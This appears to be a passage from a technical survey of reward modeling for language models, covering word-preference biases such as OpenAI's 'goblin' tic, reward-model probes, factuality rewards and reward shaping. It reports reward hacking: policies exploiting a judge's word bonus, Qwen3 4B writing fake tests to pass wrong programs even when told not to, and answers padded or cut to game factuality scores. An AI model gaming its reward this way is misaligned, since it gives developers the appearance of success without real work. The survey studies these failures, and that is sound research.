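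The two versions of the model differ in more than preference training, so Juzek and Ward also ran an experiment with people. They had Instruct write hundreds of versions of each abstract from keywords and dropped any that contained one of 21 words already well known as signs of AI writing. For 30 abstracts, they paired a version with many of the words Instruct favored with one of similar length that had few. They asked 400 people in the Global South, where companies often hire labelers, which version they preferred overall. Excluding careless participants left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of Instruct's favored words 52.4% of the time.

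This is weak evidence for a preference. The main statistical test gave a p-value below 0.01, but it treated all ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but they tested its estimate against zero instead of 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Participants also chose the word-heavy version less often when it contained "nuanced" (46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs), perhaps because that word had become conspicuous.

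If the preference is real, it can become an obvious habit in the model even if it is too slight for labelers to notice in themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the word-heavy version by $e^{0.096/0.05}$, or about 6.8. A policy that initially wrote both versions equally often would then write the word-heavy one 87% of the time.

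Juzek and Ward suggest that labelers who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. If so, the first premise fails, because the labelers are not judging the words in context. Labelers may instead read carefully but have different tastes from users, for example because they are younger or speak a different variety of English. Juzek's later paper, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), compares text by GPT-4.1 with human news writing. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), Juzek found a verb meaning "emphasize" among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. The dialect of English-speaking labelers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless models carry habits from English into other languages.

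### Habits that no single response reveals

Even a careful judge normally sees only one or two responses at a time, but overuse shows only across many. Suppose a certain metaphor makes each answer slightly livelier, and judges prefer the livelier answer every time. With a small KL penalty, the best policy then uses the metaphor in almost every answer, so it overuses the metaphor even though each judgment was correct for the response being judged. As in the coin-toss example, a fixed reward on individual responses cannot make a mix of responses the single best policy.

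Many developers now use a language model as the judge, and it may have its own word preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added such a preference to study its effect on training. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on the scores of an AI judge, which graded each finished response against a rubric. A second AI judge added 0.5 to the score if it found a chosen feature, such as specific words.

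The policy was clearly exploiting the word bonus by step 116 on instruction-following tasks and by step 91 on medical questions. After that, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score leveled off or fell. On a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bonus, and 27.3 after training with it. On a medical test, training with the bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 44.4, while training without it raised the score to 47.4.

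A bonus for self-praise had this effect much later, at steps 478 and 460. Early in training, responses with self-praise succeeded at the task less often, so the rubric score discouraged the habit. The rewarded words had almost no association with success, so the rubric score did not discourage them. Wang and colleagues built the preference into the judge themselves, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a word preference but does not estimate how common such preferences are.

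### Every token as a one-word answer

Reward models usually score long responses, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one word. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used one-word answers instead. They gave ten leading open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. Models built on Llama have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000.

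The scores depended on the question. Positive words scored higher as answers for the greatest thing ever, and negative words scored higher as answers for the worst. A list of fixed word scores would give "love" the same score for both questions. The question also affected how finely the scores distinguished between words. When it asked for the greatest thing, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in 8 of the 10 models. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only 5 of the models showed the reversal.

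The scores also depended on factors that had little to do with the question. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, this effect was still significant in 5 of the 10 models when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, and in 8 when it asked for the worst. "Sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own, scored highly as an answer to both questions.

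The most troubling scores were for words that name groups of people. One Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of any token, below "jihadists". Under a Gemma-based model, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers to questions about both the greatest thing and the worst thing. A low score is appropriate for the worst thing, since calling a group of people the worst thing ever is hateful, and a group is also an odd answer for the greatest thing. Comparing the scores with human rankings is therefore more informative.

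Christian and colleagues took these rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users among about 7,500 topics. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among humans, but 6,591st on average among the reward models. The researchers suspect that the reward models penalize the names of groups because those names appear too often in responses that labelers rejected as unsafe. The toxicity classifier that Dixon and colleagues studied had the same fault with the word "gay".

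The reward models' rankings also differed from one another. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between reward models and people and 0.55 between pairs of reward models. This means a reward model ordered roughly 65% of pairs of items the same way people did, and 78% the same way another reward model did. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Such differences would be surprising if all ten had learned only what careful judges respond to.

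These tests are limited because the website's users are not a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models did not receive. One-word answers also differ greatly from the responses used to train reward models, and lack most of the context that could show whether a word is appropriate. A computer search for longer high- and low-scoring answers found similar patterns, but the researchers did not test these formally.

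### Preferences that no labeler expressed

Some of the disagreement comes from the language models that reward models are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, applied the same method to 54 versions of the question. When asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The underlying language models' probabilities for these words showed the same split, even before any training on instructions or preferences.

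The researchers then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. With roughly 100,000 or more comparisons from another collection, the gap largely closed. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. A reward model can therefore favor a word even though no labeler's choice taught it to, which contradicts the second premise.

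A reward model may also receive the context and make little use of it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input to math reward models. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model picked the best. Average accuracy over four sets of problems was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% without selection. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions, or changing the numbers in a question, altered the scores more than removing the question did. The reward models detected mismatches, but the question was rarely needed to rank the solutions, perhaps because a written solution repeats most of the problem.

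The result does not extend to all reward models or all uses of their scores. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) compared each prompt's average reward score with its average human rating for helpfulness. The correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 across reward models, and fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. The prompt clearly mattered here, but this test compared average scores for different prompts, while Xu and colleagues mostly studied which of several solutions to one problem scored highest.

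### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

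A larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. Mentions of the creatures turned out to be concentrated in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Each personality has its own system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's message. Nerdy's prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

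OpenAI then took responses its models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it. The habit could also spread through reused outputs, because developers often use one model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words,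 though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI meant the reward to encourage a personality, and nothing in its account suggests that the reward was a word list. Responses that mentioned creatures did not score higher in every dataset. The audit compared naturally occurring responses instead of changing one word and keeping the rest, so responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward was supposed to encourage. OpenAI does not report how much higher these responses scored or give results from repeating the training without the reward.

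The equal relative rise resembles the effect of a word list, which multiplies a word's odds by about the same factor in every context. But it must have a different cause, because a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt would not change the best policy for any other prompt. The habit spread to other prompts because training changed a single network that produces the responses to all of them, and probably also because outputs were reused. The judgments may have been reasonable, since a goblin can suit a response that is meant to be playful. The incident is therefore the clearest evidence against the third premise.

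### How far a habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the goblin habit in a controlled experiment. They used supervised fine-tuning on responses that mentioned goblins, with no reward, so the experiment isolates how the habit spreads. They trained a separate model under each of 15 system prompts and also tested it under the others. They did the same for three other behaviors and used two starting models, which made 120 fine-tuned models in total.

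Habits spread more to other prompts when the training prompt was closer to the model's default behavior with no added system prompt. The researchers measured each prompt's distance from the default before training, using the model's internal representations. This distance correlated with how narrowly the habit stayed with its training prompt, at 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Qwen learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts.

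By contrast, training under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt left the goblin rate 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. This need not conflict with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI reported a relative rise, which can be large even where a word remains rare.

Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. Training under three specific prompts, one at a time, produced an average goblin rate of only 0.4% under other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the model the habit with no system prompt, the rate under other prompts was 46.4%, and further training under the specific prompts raised it to 68.0%. Once a habit is part of a model's default behavior, reinforcing it in one setting can strengthen it in others. This may have happened to OpenAI's models after goblins entered their general training data.

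### What better comparisons can correct

Whole-response judgments can thus produce the same kind of habit as a word list, but better comparisons can correct it. Suppose labelers prefer answers that use "goblin" when the topic is a fantasy game and answers that don't when the topic is databases. Unlike a word list, a whole-response reward model can represent both preferences, and more pairs of this kind can train it to score the word according to context. Juzek and Ward similarly suggest recruiting a more varied group of labelers or rebalancing the comparisons after collection.

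OpenAI's temporary fix for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, was also a rule that depends on context. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Similarly, only someone who looked at how the models used "frog" could tell that most uses were legitimate. A data filter that checks only for the word ignores this context, as a blocklist does.

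Such corrections work only if someone notices the problem and collects comparisons that separate the word from the good qualities that usually accompany it. The corrected preference may also fail to carry over to other wordings, as happened with log-ratio rewards in the paraphrase experiment.

Correcting the reward under one prompt does not stop a habit from spreading to other prompts. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that keeps the model's responses without a system prompt close to what they were before training. The usual KL penalty applies under the training prompt instead. For the Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the added penalty reduced the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

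The penalty also worked in reinforcement learning. On programming problems, Qwen3 4B could earn full reward for a wrong program by supplying its own fake test. After ordinary GRPO training under one system prompt, it did so in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade reward hacking. With the new penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains. The usual KL penalty also eliminated the cheating, but it removed most of the accuracy gains.

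A developer who wants a model to use the word "goblin" occasionally has to measure how often the word appears across many responses and make the reward depend on that frequency.

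## Human labels on sentences and phrases

When a person prefers one long answer to another, the label does not record which sentence decided the choice. The preferred answer may contain a false date, and the rejected one may be accurate but repetitive. A reward model has to infer the reasons from many such pairs, and it can learn to reward something that merely correlates with preferred answers, such as a particular word. Labels on sentences or phrases reduce this guesswork. They suit errors that a person can mark in the text, such as a false sentence, but not missing facts.

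### Three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of label in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They first fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by today's standards, on 1,000 human-written answers to ambiguous factual questions, each to be answered from supplied Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers then marked errors in the model's answers to 2,853 more training questions, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to detect each kind of error.

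| Error | Unit scored | Agreement between workers | Accuracy of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% | 70.9% |

The workers could mark any stretch of text, but two workers rarely chose the same boundaries, so the researchers scored larger units. Chance agreement inflates the agreement figures. About half of the sentence parts contained an error, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree about half the time. For missing information, which affected 75% of the answers, they would agree about 62% of the time. Similarly, a factuality model that never reported an error would have been correct on about 68% of the labeled training sentences.

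The same workers also compared answers in the usual way, by overall quality. A reward model trained on these preferences picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that overall quality is more ambiguous to judge than any one kind of error. The missing-information model also had an easier task, because the researchers generated its training pairs automatically from the workers' corrected answers.

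Annotators took about 6 minutes to mark the errors in one answer, and about the same time to compare four answers to the same question. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

### Adding up the scores

Let $T_j^k$ be the last token of the $j$-th segment that reward model $k$ scores. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\, \ell_t.$$

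The last term is the usual KL penalty, where $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the starting model's probabilities for the token. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to one with an error. The completeness model gives the finished response a single score. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. These are full-context scores. Each reward model processes the whole answer at once, so a later sentence can affect the score of an earlier one.

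Suppose the answer to a question about *Frankenstein* is "Mary Shelley wrote it, at first anonymously. It appeared in 1820." The correct year is 1818. The first sentence has two relevant parts and is true, so it earns 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1. The second is relevant but false, so it earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If the completeness model gives a score of 0.2, the end of the response adds 0.06. The return from the start of the second sentence is then −0.14; with the correct year, it would be 0.86. A single score for the whole response would also be lower with the wrong year, but the algorithm would have to compare many answers to identify the year as the cause.

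### Results on question answering

Wu and colleagues used PPO to train one policy on the three reward models and another on the preference model. The workers then marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. Preference training reduced factual errors compared with the starting policy but increased irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The policy trained on the three reward models made fewer errors of both kinds than the preference-trained one. Its answers were also more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied.

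The difference in overall quality was smaller. The workers preferred the policy trained on labeled parts in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the preference-trained policy in 24.5% (49 answers), a gap that could easily arise by chance. Still, the preference-trained policy did not do better, even though it had trained on exactly this kind of judgment.

The two policies differed in what information the labels contained, how many reward models were used, and when the reward arrived. Any of these could explain the gains.

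### A change of timing in detoxification

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating timing. GPT-2 continued web texts that tend to draw toxic replies, writing at most 48 tokens. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used classifier that gives a text a toxicity score $P$ between 0 and 1. One policy received $1 - P(y)$ at the end of the text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the score of the text so far:

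$$R_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th sentence. These changes sum to $P(\text{empty text}) - P(y)$, which differs from the whole-response reward only by a constant. If the score goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.6, then 0.5, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They total −0.5, which is 1 less than the whole-response reward of 0.5. The last sentence gets +0.1 only because it dilutes the insult before it.

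| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity is the highest score among four continuations, averaged over the prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger version of GPT-2 predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent text. Without discounting, both rewards rank all responses in the same order, so the improvement cannot come from a better definition of toxicity. It probably comes from earlier feedback, and toxicity also fell faster during training with the sentence reward.

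However, the runs also differed in other settings, including the KL weight $\beta$. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both rewards and chose combinations with similar perplexity, which gave a $\beta$ of 0.3 for the whole-response reward and 0.1 for the sentence reward. Under the formula for the best policy, the probability of a response with toxicity 0.5, relative to a harmless one, is multiplied by $e^{-0.5/\beta}$. This factor is 0.19 for the whole-response run and 0.007 for the sentence run, so the two runs had different best policies even though their toxicity rewards agreed. The lower $\beta$ probably explains part of the drop in toxicity. It does not explain the lower perplexity, because Wu and colleagues found that reducing $\beta$ raises perplexity.

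The value of $\lambda$, which controls how far back PPO carries later prediction errors, was 0.99 for the whole-response reward and 0.95 for the sentence reward. An error on the last of 48 tokens reaches the first token at 62% of its size with 0.99, but at only 9% with 0.95. A reward that arrives only at the end needs the higher value, while sentence rewards can use the lower one, which reduces noise, so the difference in $\lambda$ is partly a benefit of timing. The appendix gives no value for PPO's discount rate, $\gamma$. If it was below 1, the sentence rewards no longer add up to the same total. Timing is still the most likely source of much of the gain, but a clean test would keep $\beta$ and $\gamma$ the same in both runs.

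### Rewards that compete

In the question-answering experiment, improving one score often lowered another. Early in training, the relevance reward rose while the completeness reward fell, and after about 250 steps both trends reversed. The researchers removed one reward at a time to find out what each contributed. The scores in this table come from the reward models themselves.

| | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Relative length |
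|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 100% |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 176% |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 77% |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 92% |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts.

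The weights explain much of this. Suppose the policy copies a true but irrelevant sentence that a comma splits into two parts. The sentence earns 0.5 for being factual and loses 0.3 for each irrelevant part, a net loss of 0.1. With a relevance weight of 0.2 instead of 0.3, copying it gains 0.1. When Wu and colleagues lowered this weight from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer, and the share of factual sentences rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of relevant parts fell from 64% to 43%. They present this as a way to adapt a model to users who want shorter or longer answers. A small change in a weight can also determine whether padding increases the reward.

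### Missing information has no location

The workers could mark a false sentence in the answer, but for missing information they had to mark the sentences in the source passages that the answer should have used. The researchers therefore scored completeness on the whole response. They could in principle use the telescoping identity to credit each sentence for the new information it adds, but this would still require knowing what a complete answer contains, which can't be determined from labels on the sentences already written.

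If a reward subtracts a point for every false sentence and gives nothing for a true one, an empty response gets the maximum reward. In the experiment above, each clean segment adds +1, so an empty response no longer gets the maximum. This may be why removing the completeness reward shortened the answers by only 8%.

A reward based only on the absence of errors can shorten answers much more. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an answer 1 point if a judge model found every factual sentence in it supported, and 0 otherwise. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, answers became sharply shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers.

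If each factual sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten such sentences passes 60% of the time and one with five passes 77%. The policy can therefore raise its reward by cutting sentences at random, without becoming more accurate.

Wang and colleagues also tried using a checklist for each question of the information a good answer should cover. Two AI models wrote the checklists, and a third merged them. The table gives results for Qwen3 4B on questions about a supplied document, averaged over two AI judges.

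| Training reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| Support only | 81% | 0.43 | 4.6 |
| Checklist only | 25% | 0.85 | 28.4 |
| Support, checklist and overall preference | 58% | 0.75 | 15.4 |

Most of the gap between 81% and 25% would come from length rather than honesty if we assume independent errors and answers of average length. Under those assumptions, both policies wrote supported sentences about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the starting model. This calculation is rough, but Wang and colleagues also report that the support rate for individual claims changed much less than the other measures.

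The last row adds the three rewards with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so an answer with one unsupported sentence still earns credit for what it covers. The combined reward also transferred better to other tasks. On creative-writing prompts, where factual support hardly matters, training on support alone cut the win rate from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the combined reward raised it to 29.2%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) more simply subtracts a penalty from the pass/fail score when the answer as a whole is thin.

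### Segment scores without segment labels

Later work has mostly avoided asking people to mark errors. Yin and colleagues save the cost of detailed labels by fitting their segment scores to whole-response preferences, but those preferences don't directly show which segment made a response worse.

Training on the sum of segment scores also needs a correction for length. If an ordinary segment scored 0.5, a response with 20 of them would score 10 and one with 10 would score 5. Yin and colleagues subtract the typical score at each segment's relative position in the response, so an ordinary segment contributes about zero. They then divide by the typical spread of scores at that position and share the result equally among the segment's tokens. They report competitive gains over both whole-response and token-level rewards on three chat benchmarks.

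Factuality training still uses detailed labels, but software now assigns them. FactAlign (2024) trains on automatic labels for single sentences as well as for the whole response. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. The published FactAlign model scored 2.7 points above its starting model on a combined measure of accuracy and detail. But a model they retrained scored 2.6 points below its starting model, compared with a published gain of 24.8. They had left out the general-purpose part of the training data, and the original researchers had also found no gain without it. The sentence labels alone therefore do not explain the improvement.

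### Claim scores and the problem of filler

Another common design splits an answer into separate factual claims, searches for evidence on each, and rewards the share that the evidence supports. VeriScore is a popular tool that works this way. A policy can raise this share by correcting or dropping false claims, but also by adding easy ones. If 6 of 10 claims are supported, the score is 0.6, and adding ten obviously true claims raises it to 0.8.

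In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training with the share of supported claims as the only reward raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Some of the added facts had little to do with the question. When the reward also included a judgment of the whole answer's relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate reached 54.4%. Increasing the bonus for detail then led the trained model to make 88% more factual claims than the original model, but the win rate fell to 45.7%.

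Amatya and colleagues found the same weakness when they retrained a model with this reward, including its relevance term. About 36% of the model's biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Other methods that produced long answers had similar rates of filler, so the reward may have failed to prevent filler more than it caused it.

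Claim checkers such as VeriScore also make mistakes. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where their labels agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A claim-level reward built on VeriScore therefore penalizes many true statements because the search found no support for them.

### One verdict on the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the claim scores with a single pass/fail verdict. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a verifier model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Adding true filler doesn't raise the reward, because an answer with a contradiction still gets 0 and an answer without one already gets 1.

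They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on each reward. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of false claims in long answers, or of wrong answers to short questions. AlpacaEval measures the overall quality of chat responses.

| Qwen3 8B | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
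| Pass/fail reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

For long answers, the two rewards reduced hallucination by similar amounts, and the main difference was in quality. After pass/fail training, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the removed claims were mostly false.

"I don't know" also earns the full reward on short questions. The trained model gave this response to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the instructions required a guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

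The pass/fail reward does not remove the incentive to write less. The policy produced short, uninformative answers when the KL weight was low. Tripling the weight kept the policy close enough to the starting model that its answers stayed informative, which is what the completeness reward ensures in Wu's method.

Chen and colleagues credit their results to combining a judgment of the whole response with a pass/fail score. Judging the whole response was not enough by itself, because when the same verifier rated its factuality from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's stylistic biases. Converting VeriScore to pass/fail, with a pass mark of 50% supported claims, also lowered quality. Filler can still help an answer reach that mark. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 10 fails, but adding two obvious truths brings it to 6 out of 12, which passes.

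A fairer test of claim checking would require every claim to pass. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to answers based on supplied documents, focusing on numbers. One copy of the model turns the answer into questions about individual facts, and another answers those questions from the documents without access to the original answer. The reward is 0 if all the facts match and −1 if any differ. The rule checks each claim separately, but the reward is not a sum over claims, because errors after the first add no further penalty.

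### Whether the advantage holds up

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both kinds of reward and found almost no difference between the two. Their score, averaged over five benchmarks, combines the number of supported claims with their share of all claims.

| | Before training | Claim-level reward | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
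| Qwen3 8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

These scores do not measure relevance or style, where Chen and colleagues found the clearest advantage for pass/fail. But the results also conflict on accuracy. Removing more than half of the claims in a biography while keeping nearly all the correct ones should raise this score considerably, yet Qwen3 8B's biography score rose only from 39.90 to 40.05 after pass/fail training.

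Luo and colleagues got better results from detailed labels by using them to create training examples instead of a reward. They checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning and labeled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. Training the model to reproduce the labeled reasoning and the revised answer raised the average score to 69.11 for Qwen3 8B and 71.79 for Llama. Some of this gain may come from GPT-5's editing.

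Amatya and colleagues are more skeptical of the whole field. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five factuality methods, including FactAlign and the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and compared them on the same tests. Apart from one small gain and one apparent gain caused by one-sentence answers, no method was significantly better than the model without factuality training. They did not test Chen's pass/fail reward, and they trained each method only once, with smaller training budgets than the original ones (a tenth of the original for the claim-level reward).

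Pass/fail rewards also provide little training signal when the policy almost never passes. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 responses met every requirement, and a response that satisfied 92% of the rubric scored zero, the same as a useless one. At that rate, only about 2% of GRPO groups of six responses would contain a pass and so provide a training signal. Rewards with partial credit gave 62.2% of responses a nonzero score. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) combines the two approaches for questions that require several facts, adding the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for the correct final answer.

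## Dividing one overall score among the tokens

Detailed labels are expensive when people assign them and often wrong when software does. Dividing a single score for the finished response among its tokens requires no new labels. If the shares always add up to the original score, the best policy stays the same, so any benefit must come from faster or steadier learning. This guarantee covers only the total, so methods that base shares on later tokens can still change a single token's probability in the wrong direction.

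### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for partial progress is called shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded riding toward the goal but did not penalize riding away from it. The program learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, because it earned a reward during the part of each lap that headed toward the goal.

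Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than finishing. If each step back also loses 3, the pair totals −2, and there is no longer an incentive to go back and forth.

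Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. Choose any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives every state a number. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the reward

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The paper also shows that, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, no other change is safe in every environment.

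The proof is short. Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the policy does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### For text, the added reward is only a baseline

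A language model cannot return to an earlier prefix, because each new token makes the prefix longer. But careless shaping can still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose training rewards every rise in a prefix's score and ignores every fall, and a response starts at 0.5. If it goes straight to 0.9, it earns 0.4. If it first makes a mistake that lowers the score to 0.1 and then corrects it to reach 0.9, it earns 0.8, so the policy would learn to make mistakes and fix them.

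Now let falls count too. Let $F$ give every prefix a score, equal to the whole-response score $R$ once the response is finished, and pay each token the change it makes in $F$. This is potential-based shaping, with a potential of $F$ for unfinished text and zero for finished text. The undiscounted return from token $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\big[F(x,y_{\le k}) - F(x,y_{<k})\big] = R(x,y) - F(x,y_{<t}).$$

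With the whole score at the end, the return would be $R(x,y)$. The difference, the current prefix's score, is only a baseline, like the critic's value, and leaves the average update unchanged. (Methods that replace the sum of later rewards with a minimum need a separate analysis.)

Any scores that depend only on the prefix and the next token are changes in a potential, which is their running total. For text, the theorem's condition therefore holds exactly when the added scores have the same sum for every response to a given prompt.

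Such a method can produce gains in three ways, the first of which is by reducing noise. If a prefix already scores 0.9 and the final score is 1, the return is 0.1 instead of 1, and the update varies less from sample to sample. An inaccurate prefix score, however, can increase the noise.

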